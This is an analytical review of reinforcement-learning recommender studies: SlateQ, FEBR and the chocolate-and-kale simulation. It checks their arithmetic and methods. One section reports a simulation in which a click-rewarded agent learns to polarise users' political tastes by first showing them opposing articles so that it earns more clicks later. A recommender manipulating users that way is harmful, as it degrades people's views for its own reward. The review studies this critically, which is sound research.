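Ie and colleagues explain that full-slate Q-learning failed to balance video quality properly with users' interests. The estimated skips fit this explanation. Users watched slightly better videos but skipped nearly three times as many slates, and the lost time outweighed the benefit.

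SARSA was clearly better on engagement, the measure both agents were trained on, so a company choosing between them on that measure would deploy the agent with lower quality. An agent that gets better at earning reward may therefore lose some quality. In the main comparison, however, strategies with a higher return also had higher quality.

The reversal is small. The two agents differ in quality by 0.027 points, less than the 0.043 points by which SARSA with top-k slates differed between the main comparison (−0.491) and this one (−0.534). That agent's return also changed, from 168.4 to 170.7. The gap in return between the two agents is large enough to take seriously, but the gap in quality could easily disappear with retraining.

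Ie and colleagues also tested agents that were wrong about how users choose. In this version, users look down the slate from the top and become less likely to inspect each successive video, but the agents still assume that users compare all three at once. The best Q-learning agent had a return of 167.6 and a quality of −0.390, against 163.6 and −0.510 for the myopic agent. Its lead in return fell from 8.3 to 4.0, but planning ahead still improved both measures.

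### What a slate chosen by quality alone should achieve

Average quality is below zero for every strategy in all three comparisons. This is expected for random recommendation. If all topics are equally common, the average video has a quality of (14 × −1.5 + 6 × 1.5)/20 = −0.6, which is close to the reported −0.593.

It is much harder to explain for an agent that benefits from quality and can observe it. Suppose a simple rule ignores the user and always shows the three highest-quality videos among the ten candidates. On average, three of the ten come from high-quality topics. Even if the rule ranks videos only by their topic's average quality, the expected quality of its slate is about +1.3. Users choose by interest, which is unrelated to quality, so the videos they watch should have roughly the same average quality.

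The rule should also earn a high return. A video with a quality of 1.3 uses about 2.6 units of the budget, and skips add another 0.4 if they are as frequent as under random recommendation. A budget of 200 units would then last for about 66 videos and give a return of around 260, compared with 174.6 for the best Q-learning agent.

An agent that maximises return should do at least as well as this simple rule, so the published results do not fit the published settings. The agents may have learned policies far worse than the best one, or the experiments may have used settings other than those described. The quality column may also be on a different scale from the topic averages, although the match for random recommendation makes that less likely. The paper does not give enough information to decide between these explanations.

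The comparison between agents is still useful, because they all faced the same simulator and the planners did better than the myopic agents in each test. But the results do not establish how much quality an engagement reward could have produced there. The average of −0.306 may reflect the limits of the training more than any conflict between engagement and quality. This also matters for later work, because Lechiakh and Maurer reused the environment. In *RECSIM*, Ie and colleagues advise against using the platform's ready-made environments as benchmarks, except for research on the specific phenomena those environments model.

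### Three weeks on YouTube

Ie and colleagues also tested SlateQ on YouTube's homepage. For three weeks, a small fraction of users received recommendations from a version that was trained with SARSA and filled its slates by the top-k method. The control group's recommendations came from the existing production model, which ranked videos partly by their predicted immediate engagement.

The experimenters kept most of the system unchanged. One component still retrieved hundreds of candidate videos, and another ranked them on a combination of objectives, including clicks and expected engagement. The experimenters replaced the ranker's prediction of immediate engagement with an estimate of long-term engagement. The new model had the same inputs and network structure as the old one, so better information about the user or the video could not explain a difference in results.

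The agent's horizon extended beyond a single session. It learned from pairs of consecutive visits to the homepage and added up engagement over a fixed number of days (not given in the paper). Since users might return after an hour or after a week, the discount depended on the time between visits. For example, if γ were 0.9 and the time unit one day, engagement three days later would count for 0.9³, or 73 per cent, of its full value. The agent could therefore credit a video for bringing the user back another day, which was impossible in the simulation.

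Users who received the new recommendations spent more time engaged per session than the control group. The increase was statistically significant and lasted throughout the test. Ie and colleagues plot its size but do not state it in the text. The gains came from videos near the top of the slate, and the first three positions accounted for about 95 per cent of engagement.

The reported results include no measure of quality, such as expert judgements, average ratings or user surveys. Users may have engaged for longer because the videos were better, because they matched personal tastes more closely, or because they were harder to stop watching. The test shows that an agent can learn delayed effects on engagement from real data, despite the other influences on people's behaviour, but it doesn't show what kind of content produced those effects.

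### Changing the user to suit the recommendations

In *RECSIM*, Ie and colleagues explain that the simulated agent can raise engagement both by choosing better videos and by shifting a user's interests towards higher-quality topics. The published results do not show how much each contributed to the improvement. This matters because an agent that can cultivate an interest in good documentaries can also encourage tastes that raise its reward without benefiting the user.

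Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulate such a case with political news. An agent makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns reward for clicks. It observes only how often it has recommended each source and how often the user clicked, but its recommendations can also affect her opinions, which it doesn't observe. When a user with a political leaning receives an article from the opposing side, she becomes more likely to click on articles from her own side. Kasirzadeh and Evans base this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation, but greatly simplify the effect.

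The researchers trained a Q-learning agent on five types of user, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. With left-wing users, the agent learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session recommending mostly centrist and left-wing articles to find out what each user liked. In the second quarter, it switched mainly to right-wing articles, even though these users rarely clicked on them. For the rest of the session, it recommended mainly left-wing articles, which the users were now more likely to click. With right-wing users, it followed the same strategy with left and right swapped.

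A strongly left-wing user starts with a 0.4 probability of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 probability of clicking on either of the other kinds. If her tastes never changed, 30 left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks on average. If eight right-wing articles raised her probability of clicking on a left-wing article to 0.75, the maximum in the simulation, those eight would bring 0.8 clicks and the 22 left-wing articles after them would bring 16.5, for a total of 17.3. The agent would give up about 2.4 clicks early on to gain 7.7 later.

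Here too, the agent gives up immediate reward for later reward. Doing so can favour a better video, but in this case the later reward comes from polarisation. Planning ahead also leads to closer personalisation, because the agent first strengthens a user's taste and then caters to it.

Two other results suggest that the agent had learned this effect rather than a fixed sequence. With centrist users, whose preferences it could not shift, it recommended what they already liked. It also used the three-stage strategy on users whose click probabilities it had not encountered in training.

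The gain from this strategy was modest. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a crude policy that recommends ten random articles and then sticks to the source with the best record, and the crude policy earned a similar total reward. They find this worrying because training repeatedly led to the polarising strategy even though a less manipulative one did about as well. But the crude policy also shows some opposing articles by chance and benefits from the resulting polarisation, so we can't tell from this comparison how much an agent would earn if it left users' opinions alone.

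Like the SlateQ experiments, this simulation shows that an agent can find a delayed effect that the designers built in, but not how strong such effects are on a real platform. It also has no measure of quality, since the three sources differ only in politics. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) considers an operator who designs the rewards to influence opinions.

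Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender exploits user tampering if, in some state, it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations could not affect users' later preferences. This definition applies whether or not the change is good for the user, so it would also cover a SlateQ agent that showed someone a history video to build up her interest in a high-quality topic. Separating education from manipulation would require a further standard for which changes in taste are acceptable, and an engagement reward does not include one.

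Kasirzadeh and Evans consider estimating the user's preferences at the start, then rewarding the agent for the engagement those preferences predict instead of the clicks it receives. This is a possible remedy because the agent would gain nothing by changing the user's tastes. But if she became interested in politics on her own, the agent would keep making recommendations based on her old preferences. They suggest instead that the part of the system representing the user should not plan ahead, while reinforcement learning serves other interests, such as those of creators or society. Applying that proposal to SlateQ would remove the risk of tampering, but it would also remove the long planning horizon that let higher-quality content earn more reward.

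## The FEBR experiment: five recommenders compared on watch time and quality

Lechiakh and Maurer reused the simulated users from the SlateQ experiments to test whether a recommender that imitates experts, which they named FEBR (Expert-Based Recommendation Framework), can get people to watch better videos without reducing watch time. FEBR's users watched better videos than those of the four other recommenders, and watched for almost as long as those of the most engaging ones. This fits the claim that an engagement reward favours personalisation over quality, but the five recommenders differed in much more than their rewards.

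The paper first appeared in 2021, and a version followed at NETYS 2022, a conference on networked systems. The conference proceedings, *Networked Systems* (Koulali and Mezini, 2022), contain 20 papers chosen from 100 submissions. According to NETYS's *Accepted papers & Videos presentations*, revised papers would be published in the proceedings after the meeting, so the published version may differ in detail from the 2021 text.

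### From expert sessions to a reward

FEBR begins with sessions in which a recommender shows slates of videos to an expert. The expert picks a video, watches it and rates it on pedagogy, accuracy, importance and entertainment. The system stores the expert's interests, her choice and ratings, how long she watched, and the topic, length and quality of the candidate videos. The sequence of these steps over a session is called a trajectory.

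FEBR then uses inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. This is difficult because many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, is consistent with anything an expert might do.

To choose among them, Lechiakh and Maurer use the maximum-entropy method of Brian Ziebart and colleagues. It describes each trajectory ζ by a list of feature counts φ(ζ), which are totals over the session of whatever properties the reward may depend on. A trajectory's total reward is the weighted sum θ·φ(ζ), where θ holds one weight for each property. The method then assumes that experts follow a trajectory with probability

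P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·φ(ζ)) / Σ exp(θ·φ(ζ′)),

where the sum runs over all possible trajectories ζ′. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and those with more reward are exponentially more likely. This leaves room for mistakes, which matters because Lechiakh and Maurer do not expect experts to behave perfectly while they are busy evaluating.

Training looks for the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable. At each step, it moves the weights in the direction

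average recorded feature counts − Σ P(ζ | θ) φ(ζ).

If the experts' sessions contain more accuracy than the current weights predict, the weight on accuracy goes up. Training stops when the predicted counts match the recorded ones.

Suppose only two sessions are possible. A documentary session contains 2 units of accuracy and 1 of entertainment, and a clip session contains 0 units of accuracy and 2 of entertainment. Experts follow the documentary session in eight recordings out of ten, so the average recorded counts are 0.8 × (2, 1) + 0.2 × (0, 2) = (1.6, 1.2).

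With both weights at zero, the two sessions are equally likely, and the predicted counts are 1 for accuracy and 1.5 for entertainment. The experts' sessions have 0.6 more accuracy and 0.3 less entertainment than predicted. Adding these differences to the weights gives (0.6, −0.3), which makes the documentary session worth 0.9 and the clip session −0.6. The predicted probability of the documentary session rises to 82 per cent, which is slightly too high. Further small corrections bring the weights to about (0.55, −0.28) and the probability to 80 per cent.

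Weights of (0.69, 0) or (0, −1.39) would also give 80 per cent, so these two sessions cannot show whether the experts value accuracy, dislike entertainment or both. More varied sessions would narrow the possibilities, but an inferred reward can still fit the recordings well without matching what the experts value.

A real application has too many trajectories to list. With ten possible slates at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences of slates, even without counting the expert's responses. The method instead computes how often the current weights would lead to each state, and adds up the features state by state.

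Once it has a reward, FEBR uses value iteration, a standard way of computing the best policy, to find the slate to show in each expert state. Lechiakh and Maurer set the discount factor to 0.5. They explain that a higher value would have improved learning but taken much longer to converge. At 0.5, the current step and the next four carry 97 per cent of the total weight, so later rewards have little effect on the policy.

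### Where the experts' ratings came from

A program simulated all ten experts and generated 100 trajectories for each, of at most 20 steps. Lechiakh and Maurer do not specify how the agent that chose the experts' slates learned its policy, and the experimental section gives no rule for the experts' ratings. The experiment can therefore show that FEBR is able to copy a quality-seeking policy, but not that real experts would provide one.

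The simulated experts also choose videos in much the same way as the simulated users. The probability of picking a video is proportional to a score that depends on the person and the video, and Lechiakh and Maurer recommend the same choice model for both groups. If the score mostly reflects interest, an expert's choices show what she likes, and only the ratings she gives afterwards reflect her judgement.

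A video's quality score depends only partly on these ratings. Each score starts as a random number between −1 and 1. After an expert watches the video, the program averages her four ratings, multiplies the average by a number from 0 to 1 that represents her expertise in the topic, and adds the result to the starting score.

| Video | Starting score | Average of four ratings | Expertise | Final score |
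|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano lecture | −0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| Prank video | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.61 |

In this invented example, the expert clearly prefers the lecture, yet the prank video ends with a much higher score. If the four ratings were independent and spread evenly from −1 to 1, the random start would account for four-fifths of the variation in final scores, even with a perfect expert. The rule can also produce scores above 1, the stated maximum. Lechiakh and Maurer say that FEBR generally updates the starting score with a model like those in commercial recommenders, which combine clicks, expected engagement, satisfaction and other factors. The score would then be less random, but it would include engagement.

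Most of the catalogue had no expert rating. The experts' 1,000 trajectories contained at most 20,000 steps, and the catalogue held on the order of 100,000 videos. If an expert rated one video per step, at least four-fifths of a catalogue of 100,000 kept a score that no expert had influenced. When a user watched one of those videos, its score still counted towards the average quality that Lechiakh and Maurer report.

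### Finding an expert with similar interests

FEBR applies what it learned from experts to ordinary users by matching each user state to a stored expert state with similar interests and similar candidate videos. It then shows the user the slate that the learned policy chose for that expert state. A user who likes geology and cookery would get what the policy recommends to an expert with the same interests. This matching is the only personalisation in the version that Lechiakh and Maurer tested, and it does not learn from the user's clicks.

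Two states match if the Euclidean distance between the interests is at most 0.5 and the distance between the descriptions of the candidate videos is at most 0.1. With eight topics, the interests are close enough if each differs by 0.17 (a distance of 0.48), but not if each differs by 0.2 (0.57). If no stored state matches, FEBR picks a random slate from the user's candidates.

The paper's text describes a search for the closest expert state, but the printed algorithm stops at the first one within both limits. The order of the stored states could therefore affect the recommendations. A user might get a slate meant for an expert who barely resembles her, even though a closer match comes later in the list.

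The limit on the candidate videos is also puzzling because it is so strict that FEBR would rarely find a match. Some strictness makes sense, since an expert's slate helps a user only if she has similar videos to choose from. But a difference of 0.05 in the quality scores of all five candidates gives a distance of 0.11, which exceeds the limit even if their topics and lengths are identical. If the scores were random and the algorithm compared them in order, two sets of five would be close enough about once in 600,000 comparisons. Even with 20,000 stored states, FEBR would then find a match on scores for only about 3 per cent of user states, and the interests, topics and lengths would still have to match.

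Lechiakh and Maurer nevertheless report that FEBR matched a considerable number of user states. The program probably compared something coarser than the full list of scores, such as their average. The share of matched states affects how to interpret the results because it determines how often FEBR followed experts rather than guessing.

### The four rivals

All five recommenders served the same simulated users. At each step, the system retrieved the five videos that best fitted the user's context, and the recommender picked two. Lechiakh and Maurer chose these small numbers for technical reasons. Five videos make only ten possible pairs, few enough for full-slate Q-learning. The experiment included 3,000 independent sessions.

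| Recommender | How it picks two videos | Kind of quality it uses |
|---|---|---|
| FEBR | Follows the expert policy if the user matches an expert state, otherwise picks at random | Expert-based score |
| Full-slate Q-learning | Picks the pair with the highest estimated long-term value | Inherent quality |
| Click predictor | Picks the videos with the highest predicted click rate | Inherent quality |
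| Topic bandit | Picks the topic with the highest upper confidence bound, then high-quality videos within it | Inherent quality |
| Random choice among rated videos | Picks at random from videos with high expert ratings that fit the user's context | Expert ratings |

Inherent quality here means average appeal, as in the SlateQ experiments. The click predictor was given the true state of the user and the videos, as well as how users choose, whereas the bandit had to infer each user's interests from past responses.

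Full-slate Q-learning is the only one of the four rivals that learns the delayed effects of its recommendations. Lechiakh and Maurer justify including it partly by saying that it reaches a high average quality compared with SlateQ in small systems. The published evidence for this is weak. Full-slate Q-learning's small lead in quality over one SlateQ agent could easily disappear with retraining, and the best SlateQ agent, which they did not test, scored 0.2 points higher in a separate comparison.

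### Better videos for about the same watch time

The experiment measured total watch time and the average quality of the videos that users watched during the session. FEBR had the highest average quality of the five recommenders. Full-slate Q-learning and the topic bandit had the highest watch time, and FEBR's total was almost the same. Lechiakh and Maurer call the gain in quality significant, but the passage that reports it gives neither its size nor a statistical test, so the result supports only a ranking.

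FEBR's lead in quality is expected if its training worked, because its policy imitates experts whose ratings feed into the quality score, and three of the rivals never used those ratings. FEBR's watch time result is more informative, because it could easily have chosen high-quality videos that users skipped.

Lechiakh and Maurer also separate the steps at which FEBR followed the expert policy from those at which it guessed. Average quality was positive at the matched steps and lower over the session as a whole. They write the total as the sum of the quality at matched steps and a remainder Q′, find that Q′ is negative, and infer that the random slates probably provided low-quality content. Because both quantities are averages, the total should instead be

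total quality = w × quality at matched steps + (1 − w) × quality at random steps,

where w is the share of steps with a match. Suppose that half the steps match, with an average quality of 0.5, and that the random slates are neutral, with an average of 0. The total is then 0.25, and subtracting 0.5 from it gives a Q′ of −0.25, even though there was nothing wrong with the random slates. A negative Q′ means only that random slates were worse than expert slates. In this example, FEBR could raise its total to 0.4 by finding matches for 80 per cent of the steps, without any improvement in the expert policy.

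The hardest result to explain is FEBR's lead over the recommender that picked randomly among videos with high expert ratings. The random recommender should have had excellent quality, and it never had to fall back on unrated videos when a user did not match an expert. As a rough guide to what was achievable, suppose that the five candidate videos have independent quality scores spread evenly from −1 to 1. Even a recommender that always showed the best two would then average only about 0.5, if users chose between them by interest alone. If the random recommender averaged 0.4, FEBR would have had to match more than 80 per cent of user states, with near-perfect slates each time, to beat it.

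One possible explanation is a shortage of rated videos. If experts had rated a fifth of the catalogue and the five candidates were a random sample of it, only 26 per cent of candidate sets would contain at least two rated videos, and fewer would contain two with high ratings. The random part of the quality score may also have lowered the rival's results, since a high rating does not guarantee a high score. In either case, the comparison would provide little evidence on whether inverse reinforcement learning works better than showing people what experts rate highly.

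The bandit had to learn users' tastes, yet it achieved more watch time than the click predictor, which had information about how users choose and so should have had very few slates skipped. One difference is that the bandit picks high-quality videos within the user's favourite topic. If better videos left more time for viewing, as in the SlateQ simulations, quality may have helped the bandit achieve more watch time. Engagement and inherent quality would then have risen together, but the two recommenders differ in too many other ways to be sure.

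### Does the engagement reward explain the gap?

Lechiakh and Maurer explain the result by suggesting that an engagement reward may favour personalisation, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. FEBR differs from full-slate Q-learning, its closest rival, in how it learns, whose behaviour it learns from, what information it has about the videos and what it does in an unfamiliar state. Any of these could have contributed to the difference in quality.

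It is unclear whether the rivals had a pure engagement reward. Lechiakh and Maurer write that these recommenders try to maximise a reward "using quality and watch time as engagement metrics". They also say that they specified the reward in the user environment according to these two measures, which they use for evaluation as well. Taken literally, this means the rivals earned reward for quality as well as for watch time. The experimental section gives no formula or weights, but Lechiakh and Maurer released their source code, and the reward function in it could settle the question.

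The interpretation of this experiment depends on whether the agents' reward included inherent quality. If the agents were rewarded for watch time alone, full-slate Q-learning's lower quality would at least be consistent with the proposed explanation. If the reward included inherent quality, it would instead suggest that rewarding a video's average appeal is a poor way to get content that experts value. That finding would be useful, but it would be about the choice of quality measure, not the effect of engagement.

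The reward also matters less for some baselines than for others. The click predictor ranks videos by click rate, regardless of later reward, and the random recommender does not maximise any reward. Only full-slate Q-learning is the kind of agent the explanation describes, so the evidence about incentives in reinforcement learning comes from one baseline in a very small environment.

The reported outcomes also do not include a measure of personalisation. The results would support the explanation only if they showed that the rivals matched users' interests more closely than FEBR does and lost quality as a result. Low quality alone does not show this, because a badly trained agent can recommend poor videos that also fail to match anyone's tastes. The similar watch times do not show it either, since the bandit could have reached its total through close matching and FEBR through better videos,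 or both could have reached their totals in the same way.

### Two measures on one scale

Lechiakh and Maurer acknowledge a further problem with the quality scores. The comparison assumes that the inherent quality used by the other recommenders is the same as the expert-based quality used by FEBR. They call this unfair to FEBR, and its lead therefore "very conservative", because the other recommenders' scores may reflect how attractive a video is to a user, whereas FEBR's describe the content itself.

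This assumption can help or hurt FEBR, depending on the videos. Suppose a juice-diet video has an inherent quality of 0.6 and an expert rating of −0.1. A rival that shows it gets 0.7 points more than an expert would give. A rival that shows a dry, accurate lecture with an inherent quality of 0.1 and an expert rating of 0.8 gets 0.7 points less. The assumption is conservative only if the rivals' videos tend to be more attractive than they are good. That is plausible for recommenders trained to attract users, but Lechiakh and Maurer would have to score all the watched videos by both measures to show it.

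The two measures may also have different starting averages. In Ie and colleagues' settings, inherent quality averaged about −0.6, while FEBR's quality scores start with an average of 0. If the rivals' scores had kept even part of that negative average, FEBR would have started with an advantage. Lechiakh and Maurer used eight topics instead of 20 and a scale from −1 to 1, so they may have removed the difference, but the description of the experiment does not confirm this.

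Both averages cover only watched videos, so a recommender can raise its score by pairing each good video with one that almost nobody wants, or by leading users to skip poor videos. FEBR's high watch time makes it unlikely that its users skipped many videos and watched a few excellent ones.

The approach also assumes that the experts are reliable. The maximum-entropy method tolerates random mistakes, because it allows for experts occasionally following a worse trajectory, but it cannot detect a shared bias. If all the experts liked polished lectures and rated them as accurate without checking, FEBR would learn to recommend polished lectures, and its quality score would rise. If only some experts were biased, the learned reward would be a compromise. For example, if eight experts average 1.6 units of accuracy per session and two average 0.2, the method tries to reproduce the overall average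 of 1.32, which matches neither group.

### Why SlateQ's agents gained quality from engagement

The FEBR result seems to contradict the SlateQ experiments, but the two studies made different comparisons.

| | SlateQ, main comparison | FEBR |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | How far ahead the agent planned and how it filled slates | The whole recommender |
| Quality that counted | Inherent quality | Expert-based score for FEBR, inherent quality for most rivals |
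| Effect of quality on the session | Better videos left more time for viewing | Unclear for the expert-based score |
| Topics, candidates, slate size | 20, 10, 3 | 8, 5, 2 |
| Test sessions | 5,000 | 3,000 |

SlateQ's planners improved on the myopic agents, but their average quality remained below zero. FEBR improved on a planner not trained to seek expert-rated content. These results are compatible, since a recommender trained on an engagement reward might choose better videos than a myopic one but worse videos than one that aims directly at quality.

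Different definitions of quality probably explain much of the remaining difference. The SlateQ agents could learn the value of inherent quality from engagement alone, because higher-quality content lengthened the session. An agent trained on engagement can't learn the value of an expert's view that a video is important or accurate in this way unless that view also affects what users do.

Lechiakh and Maurer used RecSim's version of the SlateQ users, but they do not make clear whether the expert-based score affected the users' time budgets or was only a label for measuring outcomes. RecSim allows either. Ie and colleagues explain that the time a user spends on an item can depend on features hidden from the recommender, such as quality.

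The watch times are relevant to this question but do not settle it. Under the SlateQ rules, raising a video's quality from 0 to 0.3 reduces the time it uses from 4 units to about 3.68, so a user who skipped nothing would watch about 9 per cent more videos. If the expert-based score had this effect, FEBR's lead in quality should have brought extra watch time, yet FEBR only came close to the best rivals. Its users may have lost the extra time by skipping more slates, which would be unsurprising given its random fallback. But if the score had no effect on the session, similar watch time means only that FEBR's videos suited users about as well as the rivals' did.

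The size of the environments may also matter, because a larger set of candidates makes it easier to find a video that is both good and well matched. If quality is spread evenly from −1 to 1, the best three of ten candidates average 0.64, compared with 0.5 for the best two of five. The five candidates in the FEBR experiment had also already passed a filter for the user's context. The recommenders therefore had less room to improve the match, and a policy could favour quality over interest without losing much watch time. On a platform where the recommender searches a much larger and more varied pool, such a policy might lose more.

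### One algorithm with different rewards

To test whether an engagement reward lowers quality, an experimenter would have to train the same algorithm in the same environment and change only the reward. Full-slate Q-learning would work for slates of two from five candidates, and SlateQ would allow larger slates. Every version should observe the same user and video features, including the expert ratings, and have the same discount factor and amount of training.

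Each simulated video would need an inherent quality and a separate expert rating. One agent would earn reward for each minute watched. Another would earn

minutes watched + λ × expert rating of the watched video,

where λ sets how many minutes one point of expert rating is worth. Direct use of the ratings would make inverse reinforcement learning unnecessary for this test, since the experts have already put a number on each video.

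The earlier example of two videos competing for one slot shows what changing λ does. Video A had a click probability of 0.6 and a watch time of 5 minutes if clicked, while video B had a click probability of 0.35 and a watch time of 6 minutes. Suppose that experts rate A at −0.4 and B at 0.8. The expected immediate reward is then 0.6 × (5 − 0.4λ) for A and 0.35 × (6 + 0.8λ) for B. When λ is 0, A has the higher expected reward, at 3.0 compared with 2.1. Once λ exceeds about 1.73, B has the higher expected reward, and choosing it reduces expected watch time from 3.0 minutes to 2.1. The change in reward alone explains the switch, because the user, the videos and the method of choosing stay the same.

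The experimenter should also vary the link between expert ratings and later engagement. Highly rated videos would lengthen the session in one set of runs, as inherent quality does in the SlateQ simulations, and have no effect on it in another. The experimenter should also vary the correlation between expert rating and inherent quality. Otherwise, an agent trained on engagement could appear to favour videos because experts rate them highly when it was only finding attractive videos that experts happened to like. Repeating the runs with a discount factor of zero would show how much of any improvement depends on planning ahead.

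The results for every agent should include watch time, skipped slates, the user's interest in the videos she watched, and both kinds of quality for the videos shown and the videos watched. If the personalisation explanation is right, videos should match users' interests more closely and have lower expert ratings as λ falls to zero. If expert ratings fell without closer matches, a different explanation would be needed. For instance, the engagement-trained agent might be choosing videos with broad appeal that experts dislike.

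The number of training runs matters as much here as the number of test sessions. In the SlateQ experiments, average quality for the same kind of agent differed by 0.043 points between two comparisons. If average quality varied across independently trained agents with a standard deviation of 0.04, ten training runs for each reward would give the difference between rewards a standard error of about 0.018, small enough to detect a difference of 0.05 reliably. Running 3,000 more sessions with one trained agent would measure that agent more precisely, but would not show whether another agent trained on the same reward would behave the same way.

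## The chocolate-and-kale simulation: when the cost of low quality comes slowly

In the SlateQ simulations, a poor video used up extra session time as soon as the user watched it, so an agent could link the loss to the video within a few steps. On a real platform, the harm may take months to appear. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019) cites two experiments that found slow effects. In one, changes in the quality and number of ads gradually changed how readily people clicked on ads. In the other, more varied recommendations on YouTube slowly affected engagement. The paper uses a small simulation to show why reinforcement learning struggles with such effects even when its reward includes them.

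### Two kinds of item and a hidden satisfaction score

"Chocolate" items, such as provocative or distracting videos, bring high engagement immediately. "Kale" items bring less, but they make the user more satisfied with the service, and a satisfied user engages more with whatever she sees next. The agent earns reward for engagement and cannot observe her satisfaction directly.

Satisfaction, s, runs from 0 to 1. It depends on net kale exposure, p, a running tally in which each kale item adds 1, each chocolate item subtracts 1, and older items count for less:

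- next p = βp + 1 after kale, or βp − 1 after chocolate
- s = 1/(1 + e^(−τp))
- expected engagement = s × μ

Here β is the share of past exposure that carries over to the next step, τ sets how strongly satisfaction responds to exposure, and μ is the appeal of the kind of item shown. In their main experiment, Mladenov and colleagues set β to 0.9, τ to 0.25, and μ to 8 for chocolate and 2 for kale. At any level of satisfaction, chocolate's expected engagement is therefore four times kale's. Actual engagement is normally distributed around its expected value, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

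RecSim's *Developing an Environment* (2019), a programming tutorial, builds a version with slates. Each item has a kaleness k from 0 to 1, and consuming it adds 2k − 1 to the tally, plus some random noise. Engagement is log-normal, which means that its logarithm follows a normal distribution:

ln(seconds watched) ~ N(mean kμ_kale + (1 − k)μ_choc, standard deviation kσ_kale + (1 − k)σ_choc)

This formula omits satisfaction, although the text describes expected engagement as proportional to it. The tutorial's code multiplies the mean of log watch time by satisfaction, s, which has a stronger effect than proportional scaling. If μ_choc is 4 and satisfaction falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the median watch time of a pure chocolate item falls from e² (7.4 seconds) to e¹ (2.7 seconds), a drop of 63 per cent instead of 50.

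The code also reverses the kaleness scale. An item with a kaleness of 1 gets chocolate's engagement and lowers satisfaction, yet the rule for choosing from a slate still favours items with low kaleness. Given a slate with one pure item of each kind, users should pick the chocolate 73 per cent of the time according to the text, but in the code they pick it 27 per cent of the time. Anyone who reuses the code uncorrected will be studying users who prefer the healthier items.

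### When kale overtakes chocolate

Suppose a user starts with no exposure to chocolate or kale, so her satisfaction is 0.5. The table compares a recommender that shows her only chocolate with one that shows her only kale, using Mladenov and colleagues' settings but leaving out random variation.

| Recommendation | Engagement, chocolate | Engagement, kale | Total so far, chocolate | Total so far, kale |
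|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.00 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 5th | 2.38 | 1.41 | 15.6 | 6.1 |
| 8th | 1.71 | 1.57 | 21.4 | 10.7 |
| 9th | 1.55 | 1.61 | 22.9 | 12.3 |
| 15th | 1.02 | 1.75 | 30.1 | 22.5 |
| 23rd | 0.76 | 1.81 | 36.9 | 36.8 |
| 24th | 0.74 | 1.81 | 37.6 | 38.6 |

Kale brings more engagement than chocolate from the ninth recommendation onwards, but it needs 24 recommendations to make up for its slow start. In the long run, engagement settles at 0.61 per recommendation for chocolate and 1.85 for kale. Whether kale has the higher return depends on the discount factor γ.

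| Discount factor | Return, chocolate only | Return, kale only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20.7 | 14.8 |
| 0.95 | 30.3 | 32.4 |
| 0.99 | 83 | 179 |

Kale does not have to overtake at all. It eventually brings more engagement per recommendation only if

e^(τ/(1 − β)) > μ_choc/μ_kale.

With the published settings, the left-hand side is e^2.5, or about 12.2, and the right-hand side is 4. If τ were 0.05, the left-hand side would be 1.65, and chocolate would stay ahead forever. Whether higher quality leads to more engagement therefore depends on the numbers the designers chose, much as it depended on the session budget in the SlateQ simulations.

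An agent can also mix the two. Mladenov and colleagues calculate that kale is the better recommendation until the user's satisfaction reaches a certain level, above which chocolate is better. For example, repeating the pattern kale, kale, chocolate earns an average reward of 2.86 per recommendation, 55 per cent more than kale alone. The user's satisfaction then moves between 0.66 and 0.73, compared with 0.92 on kale alone. So even a perfect planner with a long horizon would not keep her as satisfied as possible, because it would show kale to build up her satisfaction and then show chocolate while she was satisfied enough to engage with it.

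### Why the right objective is not enough

Suppose the user's satisfaction is 0.5, γ is 0.95, and the agent will follow the kale, kale, chocolate pattern after this step, whatever it shows now. Chocolate brings 3.0 more engagement than kale at this step, but it also lowers her satisfaction for some time, which reduces discounted later engagement by about 2.8. Chocolate's net advantage is about 0.2, out of a total return of around 52.

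Random variation in engagement alone gives the return a standard deviation of about 1.6. The agent would have to try each option about 500 times from the same starting point to detect a difference of 0.2 at two standard errors. A large platform has enough data for that, but the agent also has to identify the starting point, which is difficult because satisfaction is hidden. If it overestimates satisfaction by 0.1, it overestimates chocolate's immediate gain by 0.6, three times the net advantage. Errors that large would be common in the tutorial's environment, where the agent observes satisfaction with noise of standard deviation 0.1.

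More data doesn't remove this second kind of error. An agent that can't tell two levels of satisfaction apart learns one blended value for both, and the blend depends on what the recommender was showing when the data came in. Mladenov and colleagues give a bound on how large the error can become. If the agent's summary of the user's history predicts her next state to within ε, its estimated values can be wrong by up to

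ε × r_max/(1 − γ)²,

where r_max is the highest possible expected reward at one step. When the best option's advantage is less than twice this error, the agent may choose the wrong option. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 makes the bound 25 times larger. The longer horizon that gives kale its higher return thus also leaves more room for error in the estimates.

The paper demonstrates the problem by adding noise to the satisfaction level and training a Q-learning agent ten times. The estimated values of chocolate and kale were practically indistinguishable except at the highest satisfaction levels, and the resulting policies were very poor.

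The simulated user is also easier to learn about than a real one. Her past exposure loses half its weight in about seven steps, whereas Mladenov and colleagues estimate that a real recommender can influence hidden states over 10,000 to 100,000 steps. With γ at 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for only 0.004 per cent of its value. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022) describe a similar difficulty with return visits, which are sparse and only weakly connected to any single recommendation.

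### Repeating recommendations and penalising switches

If the difference between two options is too small to detect, one remedy is to make the options more different. Mladenov and colleagues call this advantage amplification and propose two ways to do it.

With temporal aggregation, the agent chooses chocolate or kale and then repeats that choice for k steps. From a starting satisfaction of 0.5, one recommendation moves the user to 0.56 or 0.44, a gap of 0.12. Five in a row move her to 0.74 or 0.26, a gap of 0.47, which is much easier to distinguish from noise. The differences in reward also add up over the five steps.

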